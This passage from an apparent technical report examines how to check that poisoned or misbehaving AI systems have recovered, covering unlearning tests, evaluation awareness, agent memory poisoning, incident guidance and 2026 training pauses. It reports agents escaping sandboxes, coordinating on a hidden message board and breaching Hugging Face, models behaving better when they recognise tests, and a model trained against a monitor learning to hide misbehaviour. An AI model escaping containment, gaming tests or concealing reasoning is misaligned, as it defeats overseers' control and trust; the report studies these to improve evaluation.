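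The 2025 edition applies to devices with AI. A broader version for all devices, FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), was still a draft in May 2026. The criteria are less settled for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on assessing their risks, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one idea in the paper, a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and FDA is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

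## Checking that the measures measure recovery

A strict pass mark doesn't help if the outcome measure misses the damage. The customs depot's repaired model filed none of 300 starred boxes as documents, which met the 1 per cent limit. But suppose the testers had printed the stars in paler ink than the supplier's, and the poisoned model didn't react to pale stars. The poisoned model would have passed the same test before the repair, so the repaired model's pass would be no evidence that the repair had worked.

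Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is meant to capture. Psychologists use the idea to study things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents it as a solution to a crisis in AI testing, provided that researchers also adopt the formal models behind it, which few have done. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that evidence of construct validity is systematically lacking, and cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in support.

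*The Benchmark Trap* also describes a framework by Wallach and colleagues that separates a loose idea, a precise definition of it, the instrument and the resulting measurements. At the depot, the loose idea is that the model has recovered. The definition might be that a printed star no longer changes how the model files a box. The instrument is the 300 starred boxes and a rule for counting, and the measurement is zero out of 300. Pale ink is a flaw in the instrument. If the supplier had planted a second trigger, the flaw would be in the definition, and printing darker stars wouldn't fix it.

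### Five kinds of evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) define several kinds of validity evidence for AI evaluations. With reliability and sensitivity to known faults added, the list for a recovery measure looks like this:

| Evidence | Question about the measure | A check at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover everything that matters? | Use stars of every size and colour that the supplier printed |
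| Sensitivity | Does it move when a tester adds or removes a known fault? | Run the same boxes through the poisoned model and a clean retrain |
| Convergence | Does it agree with independent measures of the same thing? | Compare the test result with what inspectors find in a random sample of starred boxes |
| Reliability | Does it repeat? | Have a second team photograph new boxes and run the test again |
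| Prediction | Does it forecast later failures? | Compare each repair's score with the starred boxes that the model later misfiles |

A measure can be reliable without being valid. The pale-ink test, for example, would give zero every time. Reliability still needs care. *Cyber Resiliency Metrics, Measures of Effectiveness, and Scoring* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2018), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, calls for specifying each metric closely enough for others to repeat the evaluation. For the depot, that means recording the ink, the star's size, the camera and the counting rule.

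Teams easily neglect content when they think of recovery as a drop in performance followed by a rise. Bodeau and colleagues point out that this view assumes timely detection, but an attacker can work unnoticed for a long time or steal data without disrupting anything. They call performance metrics necessary but not sufficient. A recovery curve of the depot's ordinary accuracy would have stayed flat the whole time that starred boxes went uninspected.

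A measure should also have discriminant validity, which means it should not track things unrelated to what it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the ideas of convergence and discriminant validity to examine 56 AI benchmarks. The attack success rate alone lacks discriminant validity, because it also falls to zero if a botched repair makes the model file every box as machine parts.

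### Planting a fault to test the measure

Evidence of sensitivity is the easiest to produce, because a tester can create the fault. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* to test unlearning methods and the measures researchers use to judge them. They poisoned a training set, trained a model on it and measured the effect. They then gave an unlearning method the complete list of poisoned samples and measured the effect again. Because the list was complete, any remaining effect was due to the method rather than to poisoned samples that a search had missed.

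Pawelczyk and colleagues give three cases that show why the model's error on the deleted data, a common check, is misleading. If the operator deletes an entire class, a model retrained without that class fails on the deleted images, so a high error is expected. If the operator deletes a random sample of ordinary images, the retrained model still gets most of them right, so a high error is a sign of damage. If the original model already misclassified the deleted images, nobody can predict how the retrained model will classify them.

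Researchers more often use a membership-inference test, in which an auditor tries to tell whether a sample was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on data they were trained on, so the standard version flags a sample as training data if the model's error on it is at or below a threshold. If the auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of samples that were never in the training data, the test should also flag 1 per cent of the deleted samples after perfect unlearning.

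Most of the eight methods did well on this test. But at such low false-alarm rates, the test did no better than chance even before unlearning, when the model had been trained on the samples to be deleted. An auditor who ran the test only after unlearning would have credited the methods with removing something the test could not detect in the first place.

### The Gaussian poisoning test

Pawelczyk and colleagues replaced the standard test with one based on noise they added to training images. For each image x they chose to poison, they drew a random number for every pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. They added this noise, ξ, to the image, left the label unchanged and recorded ξ. The noise is too faint to see and barely affects accuracy, but training leaves a trace of it in the model.

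To look for the trace, they went back to the original image without the noise and calculated g, the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels. It shows how the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then computed

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the inner product (multiply the two numbers for each pixel and add up the results) and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the model has learned nothing from ξ, the values of I over many images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it has learned from the noisy image, moving the original image towards the noisy one should lower the error, which pushes the values below zero.

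Suppose an image has three pixels, ε is 0.2, ξ is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and g is (−2, 1, −2), which has length 3. The inner product is −0.4 − 0.1 − 0.6 = −1.1, so I is −1.1/0.6, or −1.83. For comparison, the tester draws fresh noise that the model never saw, say (−0.1, 0.2, 0.1). The inner product is then 0.2, and I is 0.33. A single value of −1.83 could occur by chance, so the tester averages over all the poisoned images.

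In one experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 750 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with noise. The measure averaged 0.01 for fresh noise and −0.35 for the planted noise. After they applied an unlearning method to remove the poisoned images, the average for the planted noise was still −0.23, so about two-thirds of the trace remained. If the 750 values are independent, their average has a standard error of 1/√750, or 0.037, which puts −0.23 about six standard errors from zero.

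The test needs only one trained model, while the more accurate membership tests require hundreds. But the tester must add the noise before training, so the depot couldn't use the test on the images its supplier had already manipulated. The depot could use the test in a rehearsal, to choose between repair methods or to check a less demanding measure.

### What the eight methods left behind

Each method could use up to 10 per cent of the compute used in the original training. The table shows results for six of them on CIFAR-10 with 750 noisy images. The detection rate is the share of noisy images that the Gaussian test identifies when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of comparison cases.

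| Method | How it works | Detection rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 2.8 per cent | |
| GD | Trains further on the remaining data | 2.8 per cent | 90.2 per cent |
| CFk | Trains only the last layers further | 2.7 per cent | 90.2 per cent |
| EUk | Retrains the last layers from scratch | 2.6 per cent | 88.8 per cent |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the error on the poison while training on the rest | 2.4 per cent | 85.0 per cent |
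| GA | Only raises the error on the poison | 1.8 per cent | 62.1 per cent |
| NGD | Like GD, with random noise in each step | 1.5 per cent | 87.3 per cent |
| Full retrain | Leaves out the poison | 1.0 per cent (expected) | 89.9 per cent |

The other two methods were Scrub and SSD. SSD failed at every setting, even though it had removed a backdoor in Goel and colleagues' tests when only a tenth of the poisoned data had been identified. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the different results to differences between the attacks, so success against one kind of attack is weak evidence of success against another.

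The detection rates fall within a narrow range. Of 750 noisy images, 2.8 per cent is 21 and 1 per cent is about 8, so a single run could easily rank two methods in the wrong order. The published results are averages, typically over eight runs for image models. With GPT-2, a small language model trained here to judge film reviews, the test identified 11.9 per cent of the poisoned reviews before any repair, at a setting where chance alone would give 10 per cent. That left hardly any effect for a repair to remove.

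The methods ranked differently against other attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues also altered 1,250 images to make the model worse at everything, which cut its accuracy to 69.6 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for a retrained model. GD raised the poisoned model's accuracy to 86.7 per cent, although it had removed none of the noise in the Gaussian test. CFk and EUk lowered it to 63.8 and 43.3 per cent. The paper's text describes Scrub as a complete failure against this attack, but its table shows an accuracy of 84.2 per cent, recovering most of the lost accuracy. An operator who measured only accuracy would have chosen GD and might have left a hidden fault in place.

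A planted fault also has to affect the model before a tester can measure its repair. The team used Witches' Brew to make models misclassify particular images, but in 71.2 per cent of cases the attack failed before any repair. If a tester included those cases, a repair that did nothing would appear to succeed 71 per cent of the time.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the repairs fell short, and support them with experiments on simpler models. First, the poison moved the weights further than the same number of ordinary images did, so undoing it takes more training than the methods could use. Second, in a simple regression task, the change needed to undo the poison was nearly at right angles to the changes that training on clean data produces.

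The Gaussian test still doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, because the noise is harmless. A model could keep a trace of the noise without having a backdoor, and a repair that erased the noise might leave a backdoor working.

### Measures for household robots

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes recovery measures for agents that act in a physical world, and tests them on simulated household robots. Its main measure, recovery cost, counts the extra work between a disruption and the return to acceptable progress:

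C = (1/W) Σ (Δτ / τ*) × g

Here W is the normal amount of work left at the moment of disruption, Δτ is the time a step takes, and τ* is the usual time for such a step. In this formula, g is a score for how far planning, physical effort and risk exceed their usual levels, not a gradient. Suppose a robot has 10 units of work left when it drops a cup. If it needs five steps to recover, each taking twice the usual time with g at 3, then C is 5 × 2 × 3 / 10 = 3.

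A second measure, β, is the largest change in how erratic the robot's progress is, divided by the size of the change in its instructions or surroundings that caused it. The third, stress capacity, is the highest disturbance level λ, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a safety margin stays at or above zero. To calculate the margin, the evaluator first finds a ratio for each of progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety. This is the result divided by the required level or, where lower is better, the limit divided by the result. The margin is the average of the lowest ratios, minus 1. Averaging can hide a failure. If the two lowest ratios are 0.9 and 1.2, the margin is +0.05, although the robot has missed one requirement.

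The experiments covered 400 household tasks and ten agent systems. In successful episodes, average recovery cost was 11.6 without disturbance and 36.3 with physical disturbances. (The abstract gives the difference as 25.2, but the difference between these figures is 24.7.) Recovery cost also rose with the severity of the stress, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the two always rise together. Two systems that completed almost the same share of tasks, 56.3 and 55.8 per cent, had recovery costs of 57.3 and 11.9.

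These results are good evidence that the measure is sensitive, and they show that success rates don't capture differences in effort. They are weaker evidence for this formula, because a plain count of extra steps would probably also rise when someone disturbs a robot. The paper also reports that the safety margin falls as recovery cost rises, but this is partly true by definition, because recovery cost is one of the terms in the margin. A low recovery cost isn't always good either, since the system with the lowest, 6.5, completed only 38.5 per cent of its tasks, possibly because it stopped early.

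A measure can also respond to disturbance without predicting harm. A recovery cost of 36 does not estimate how often a robot will break something or hurt someone in a real home. All the tests took place in a simulator, and the paper leaves to future work whether the results carry over to physical robots.

### Controls a tester can run

The depot's testers could have discovered the pale ink in an hour by running the same 300 boxes through the poisoned model. The poisoned model would have been a positive control, which is a case known to have the fault, while a negative control is a case without it. The numbers below are illustrative.

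| Control | Expected number filed as documents | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrain | 0 of 300 | The test fails good models |
| Unrepaired model | About 290 of 300 | The test can't detect the fault |
| Half-repaired model | About 150 of 300 | The test misses or exaggerates partial faults |

To build the half-repaired model, the company could correct the labels on all boxes with large stars and leave the false labels on those with small stars. It would then have to check that the resulting model responds only to small stars, and use equal numbers of large and small stars in the test. Removing half of the manipulated photographs usually won't halve a backdoor, because a fifth of the poison can be enough to plant it.

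*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a preprint covering two small open models, shows what such a control can reveal. Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then tested for side effects such as taking resources or access that a task didn't require. The table shows the drop in how often one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the acceptable answer on that test, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

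| Share of harmful training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50 per cent | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75 per cent | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90 per cent | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100 per cent | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

When the model wrote out step-by-step reasoning before answering, Kaplan's measure detected a 12-point fall between the two extremes. If he had tested only those extremes, the measure would have looked sensitive. But the version with 75 per cent harmful answers passed the same test, with a result that ruled out a change of more than about 3 points, and its behaviour was 30 points worse when he switched the reasoning off. An operator who tests a repair with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could make the fault reappear.

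To check convergence, Kaplan measured the model's internal activity along a direction that other researchers had linked to power-seeking. At 75 per cent harmful answers, this reading and behaviour with reasoning off had each moved 71 per cent of the way to their values at 100 per cent. But the reading had poor discriminant validity, because training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making behaviour worse. A tester can use the reading to detect that a model has changed, but needs a harmless comparison model to tell whether the change is bad.

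Kaplan also compared each of 40 model versions and settings with itself by having it answer the questions twice. The two sets of answers differed significantly in 2 cases, as many as chance would produce. Such a comparison shows how large a difference the tester should ignore. The smallest change that a test will detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors, and detecting a change half that size takes four times as many questions.

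Whoever scores the results should not know which model produced them, because someone who expects the repaired model to do well may read an ambiguous answer in its favour. The tester can remove the model names and shuffle the repaired model's outputs together with those of all the controls before scoring. When software does the scoring, people should label a sample without seeing the software's verdicts. In Kaplan's check of 60 replies, the software's labels matched the reviewers' on 96 per cent of the replies that took a clear position. This is modest support, because the reviewer who labelled all 60 was an AI assistant, and the only human reviewer, Kaplan himself, labelled just 20.

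### When a model recognises the test

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts from evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

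Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.87 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. The newest model from each of the three companies scored higher than its predecessors, so later models may score higher still. The scores also depend on the choice of real transcripts, because which model wrote them explained 11 per cent of the variation in ratings.

Li and colleagues asked models directly, so they treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The scores also don't show whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so in written reasoning and acting on it. Evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. The survey of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized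 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that strengthening or weakening a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied across models. Adding remarks about being tested to the written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often models acted covertly in one study but had at most small effects on answers in another.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested is a poor way to decide whether a result is sound. In Kaplan's experiments, the model made such remarks on 75 per cent of questions when the prompt contained 100 harmful examples, yet its answers did not get worse.

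Comparing a model before and after a repair removes the effect of test recognition only if the repair doesn't change how often the model recognises tests. It may change this. In Kaplan's study, a model trained on risky financial advice made remarks about being tested on 34 per cent of questions, compared with 11 to 15 per cent for the untrained model and its medical versions. Suppose the postal company has an AI agent that handles refund claims, and attackers have manipulated it into approving false ones. A repair cuts false approvals from 20 to 2 per cent on the standard test, but only from 20 to 11 per cent on false claims written to look like ordinary customer messages. If a clean model scores the same on both sets, the disguised claims aren't simply harder, and the repair probably works better when the agent can tell that it is being tested.

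Sometimes the tester has to report no result. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Repairs tuned to the test

People can also fit a repair to a test, even without meaning to. If engineers rerun the depot's 300 boxes after every adjustment and keep the changes that help, they will eventually get zero failures, perhaps because the model has learned those particular stars, boxes and lighting. Anthropic's safety training on conversations had a similar effect. It fixed the model's behavior on the conversational tests but not on all of the agent tests.

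Penalising a model for faults that a measure detects can teach it to hide them. Kaplan describes work by Baker and colleagues, who used a second model to read the first model's written reasoning and penalised the first model whenever the second detected misbehaviour. The first model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. After that training, a clean report from the second model was no longer evidence of good behaviour.

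*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* used its own measures to guide improvements. One change, meant to help the robot cope with severe stress, raised task completion from 83.3 to 91.7 per cent but also raised recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. Another change cut recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but completion under stress fell from 88.7 to 81.9 per cent. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between kinds of resilience. An operator who tracked only the measure that each change targeted would have counted both changes as successes.

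The company can directly estimate how much the repair was tuned to the first test by running a second test that the engineers have never seen. Suppose other staff prepare 300 more starred boxes, with different printers, lamps and packing, and the repaired model files 24 of them as documents. The error rate has risen from zero on the first test to 8 per cent on the second, which suggests that the repair works less well on the problem in general than on the first test. The company should also test a cleanly retrained model on both sets, in case the new boxes are harder for any model. Once the engineers have used the second result to change the repair, they have tuned it to that set too, and the company needs new boxes for the next test.

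### Whether the measures predict later incidents

*Measurement Without Validity* describes predictive validity as whether a score predicts performance in real use. A recovery measure has predictive validity if systems that score better after repair have fewer incidents later. Pawelczyk and colleagues, Kaplan and *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* did not track repaired systems in real use, so their results can't show whether their measures have predictive validity.

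Min and colleagues' laboratory results for six backdoor defences suggest that testing straight after repair is a poor way to predict relapse. The rank correlation between attack success straight after repair and attack success after further training is about −0.1, so a defence's rank on the first test barely predicted its rank on the second. Six defences are too few for a firm estimate, but this pattern would be unlikely if the first test predicted relapse well.

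Testing whether scores predict incidents in real use would require many repaired systems. Suppose 10 per cent of systems that score well have an incident within a year, compared with 30 per cent of those that score badly. A study would need about 60 systems in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few operators repair that many systems, so operators would have to pool their records and define scores and incidents in the same way.

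The records would also mostly cover systems that passed their tests, because operators rarely put a failed system back into use. If every recorded system had an attack success rate between 0 and 1 per cent, the company couldn't tell from the records whether systems with a rate of 10 per cent have more incidents. It could fill part of the gap by running rejected models on copies of live inputs, without letting their outputs take effect, and counting their errors.

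## Deciding when a model or agent may return to service

The postal company's parcel classifier is a file of weights that labels photographs. When a version passes its tests, the company can install exactly that version. A deployed language model is harder to restore because its behaviour also depends on its instructions and the text it reads. An agent also has a memory, passwords and tools, and reloading old weights may not restore these or undo the effects of its actions.

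### What has to be restored in an agent

Suppose a company's refund agent reads customers' claims, looks up the refund policy and similar past cases, and pays the claims it finds valid. An attacker has planted a false note in its memory that exempts sellers with "gold" status from sending a photograph of the damage. Over three weeks, the agent pays 400 false refunds totaling €24,000. The company then reloads the model weights from a month ago. The attack never changed the weights, so the agent keeps reading the note and paying false claims.

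| Part of the system | Damage that old weights leave in place | Check before the agent returns |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Someone edited them during the attack | Compare the text with the approved version |
| Memory | The false note | Remove suspect entries, then submit false claims |
| Retrieval data (documents the agent looks up) | A forged page in the refund policy | Compare each document with its source and rebuild the index |
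| Credentials | The attacker has a copy of the payment password | Cancel it and issue a new one |
| Tools | The agent can still make larger payments than it should | Compare its permissions with the approved list |
| Outside effects | 400 refunds have left the company's account | List every payment from the logs and reverse what the bank can |

Even if the bank recovers €15,000, the company has lost €9,000. Outside effects can also feed back into the agent. The case history now lists the 400 false refunds as approved claims, so when the agent looks up similar cases, it finds 400 precedents for paying without a photograph. Deleting the note doesn't help until staff have corrected the history too.

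The company also needs a clean saved copy of each part. If it saves the weights every month but has never saved the memory, it has no clean memory to restore, and staff must check the entries one by one or delete them all, including the notes about real customers. Once the parts are clean, the company should test them together, because a memory that was harmless with last month's model may mislead an older one.

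### What incident guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance on these parts comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises responders to roll back agent states as well as models, remove unsafe memory, and update the sources an agent retrieves from. They should copy the weights and the database of retrieved documents before containing the incident, because a reset destroys the evidence of what went wrong. Before returning a system to production, they should try to reproduce the attack and have a red team (testers who play the attacker) look for new attacks. They should then restore service in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at key stages.

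The framework's recovery table lists "verification criteria" and "required approvals" but doesn't fill in either. Its sample procedure for spotting poisoned training data counts a data point as anomalous above a threshold of 0.85, but its sample procedure for a poisoned memory has no equivalent threshold for recovery. In the memory procedure, responders delete or relabel the bad entries, reset the agent if the attack affected its planning, then log the incident and close it. A team could follow every step without checking whether the agent now behaves properly. In the framework's sample division of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, but there is no entry for returning it to service.

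Japan's AI Safety Institute has published a more general guide, the *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). It rates systems on observability (how far people can follow a system's data and decisions) and controllability (how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour). If the postal company can see which memory entry led to the false refunds, it can remove that entry and keep the rest, but if it can only switch the agent off, it has to stop all refunds. The institute calls the approach a conceptual framework and leaves detailed procedures to later guides, so a company can use it to prepare for an incident but not to decide that one is over.

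In the United States, NIST is adapting its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In mid-November 2026, the web page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the draft, NIST IR 8596, as under review after public comments. (NIST has renamed the project after "super intelligence", but the draft's title still refers to artificial intelligence.) Until the profile is finished, companies have the general framework. Under version 2.0 (2024), they should verify back-ups before using them, check the integrity of what they restore, and declare the end of recovery "based on criteria", which they have to choose themselves.

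A company that adopts the guidance as written still has no pass mark, because guidance for every kind of AI system can hardly name one number. A limit of 1 per cent that might be strict for refunds might be reckless for explosives. For the refund agent, the company might require that the agent pay fewer than 1 per cent of false claims, with 95 per cent confidence, and that its rate of wrongly refused claims stay within a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points of the staff's rate. It might also require that somebody has reviewed every memory entry made since the earliest plausible date of the attack, and that the finance director signs the decision.

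### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes part of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their measures can include back-up and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning in use, providers must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning, as happened with the 400 precedents.

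Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, but providers have to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. That declaration could serve as a baseline after an incident. If a recruitment system's instructions give an accuracy of 92 per cent and the repaired version reaches 88 per cent, the provider can't accept the lower figure and leave the instructions unchanged.

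Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the market surveillance authorities. The provider is the first to judge whether a repair has restored conformity, but a repair that substantially modifies the system requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43.

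These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

### Going back to the previous version

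Developers have been deciding under their own rules when a model may return to service. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began fully restoring the previous version on 28 April.

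OpenAI's baseline was the previous version, and its evidence was that people had used that version without a comparable problem. It had no pass mark for sycophancy and didn't need one, because it was restoring a known model rather than repairing the new one. Full restoration has this advantage only if the developer has a recent version that was acceptable and the fault is in what it rolls back. OpenAI noted that users' stored memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, and rolling back the weights doesn't change those memories.

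A restart in July 2026 shows the risk of restoring only one part of a system. OpenAI was running agents through cybersecurity evaluations in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but some agents had obtained internet access and were sharing information on an improvised message board. OpenAI reports that by 4 July their activity had caused an outage on an internal server. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed the evaluations before anyone had understood what the message board implied about the agents and their containment. Later that month, agents in such an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

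The server had recovered by the standard for a server outage, but neither the rebuild nor the removal of the message board changed how the agents behaved. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### The pauses and restarts of 2026

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Staff examined each paused workload (a training run, evaluation or other job) to decide whether it could safely resume. Many stayed paused until they had moved to a more secure environment, and safety research moved first. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

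OpenAI was also preparing a new model, Astra, which had taken no part in the incident but seemed able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. The condition for restarting was less definite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the large training run restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place.

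The condition that requirements be in place, like ISO's definition of recovery as policies, procedures and processes, covers the work done but not whether the controls succeed. As evidence of whether they do, OpenAI offered test results comparing Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. In a set of requests for prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

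Astra behaved much better than its predecessor on these tests, but the predecessor failed more than half the time, so it is an easy baseline. Astra's zero failure rate is more impressive, though how much it shows depends on the number of tests. If there were no failures in 100 independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

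Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a different position in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports its view that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of the month, however, Anthropic had announced a partial pause. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. A partial pause lets useful work continue, but the developer must correctly identify the risky activities and set a restart condition for each.

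OpenAI paused training again in September, this time for 11 days, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI announced this on 23 October. In the meantime, OpenAI had cut training off from the live internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired.

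The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's conclusion that its tests had revealed no simple way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. This is the closest OpenAI's explanation comes to a criterion for resuming training. This criterion would still allow routes that are difficult to exploit and easy routes that the monitors can detect. It makes sense only if monitoring is reliable and people can stop a model before it does harm.

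There is some evidence for both. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. During the September incident, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central control that stops a model at most 35 seconds after someone decides to intervene. If the control fails, it blocks frontier research models until it works again.

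The September result is better evidence than the replay, because the engineers had the July recording when they improved the monitoring, and recorded agents can't react to the changes. But one detected breach can't show how many the system misses. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that assess AI safety, had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

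OpenAI made all the decisions in the table, and the last column gives the condition as the company described it.

| Decision | Baseline | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The version before the update | Return to a version already in use |
| Cyber evaluations, July 2026 | The server before the outage | Known weakness closed and server rebuilt |
| Large training run, August 2026 | A fixed set of security requirements | The requirements are in place |
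| Astra's release, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, for the behaviour tests | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" |
| Frontier training, October 2026 | A fixed requirement for containment | No easy and hidden route to the internet found |

The conditions are qualitative, so an outsider with all of OpenAI's test results could still disagree with the company about whether the results met them.

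### Restricted return

A system can also return to service with less freedom than before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a 2026 case involving an internal model built to work alone for long periods. After the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so some faults appear only in use. It stresses that it could catch them because the first deployment was small and monitored.

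OpenAI also restricted Astra's release. It offered the model widely but gave the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first. It warned other users that extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, which is one drawback of returning a model to service with restrictions.

Restricting an agent changes what its developer has to prove before returning it to service. In the example, the refund agent's false payments averaged €60, and about four false claims arrive on an ordinary day. If the company limits each automatic refund to €20, four false claims can cost at most €80 a day, even if the agent pays all of them. An attacker could send hundreds of small claims, so the company also limits automatic refunds to €500 a day in total. That is the most it can lose on them in a day, whatever the agent's error rate.

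The company still needs that rate before it can lift the limits. A 1 per cent limit requires about 300 false claims with none paid, as with the starred boxes at the customs depot. At four false claims a day, that takes 75 days. Staff could shorten the wait to about nine days by adding 30 invented false claims a day to the queue. The invented claims have to resemble real ones, and staff must keep them out of the agent's memory and case history so that the test doesn't change the system it measures.

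A restriction can also hide the fault. If staff approve every payment, they may catch all the agent's mistakes, and the accounts will show no false refunds. The company therefore has to count the refunds the agent proposed rather than the ones that were paid. It should also write down in advance which results will lift or tighten each restriction. Otherwise staff may keep extending the trial until they get a good week.

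### Retirement

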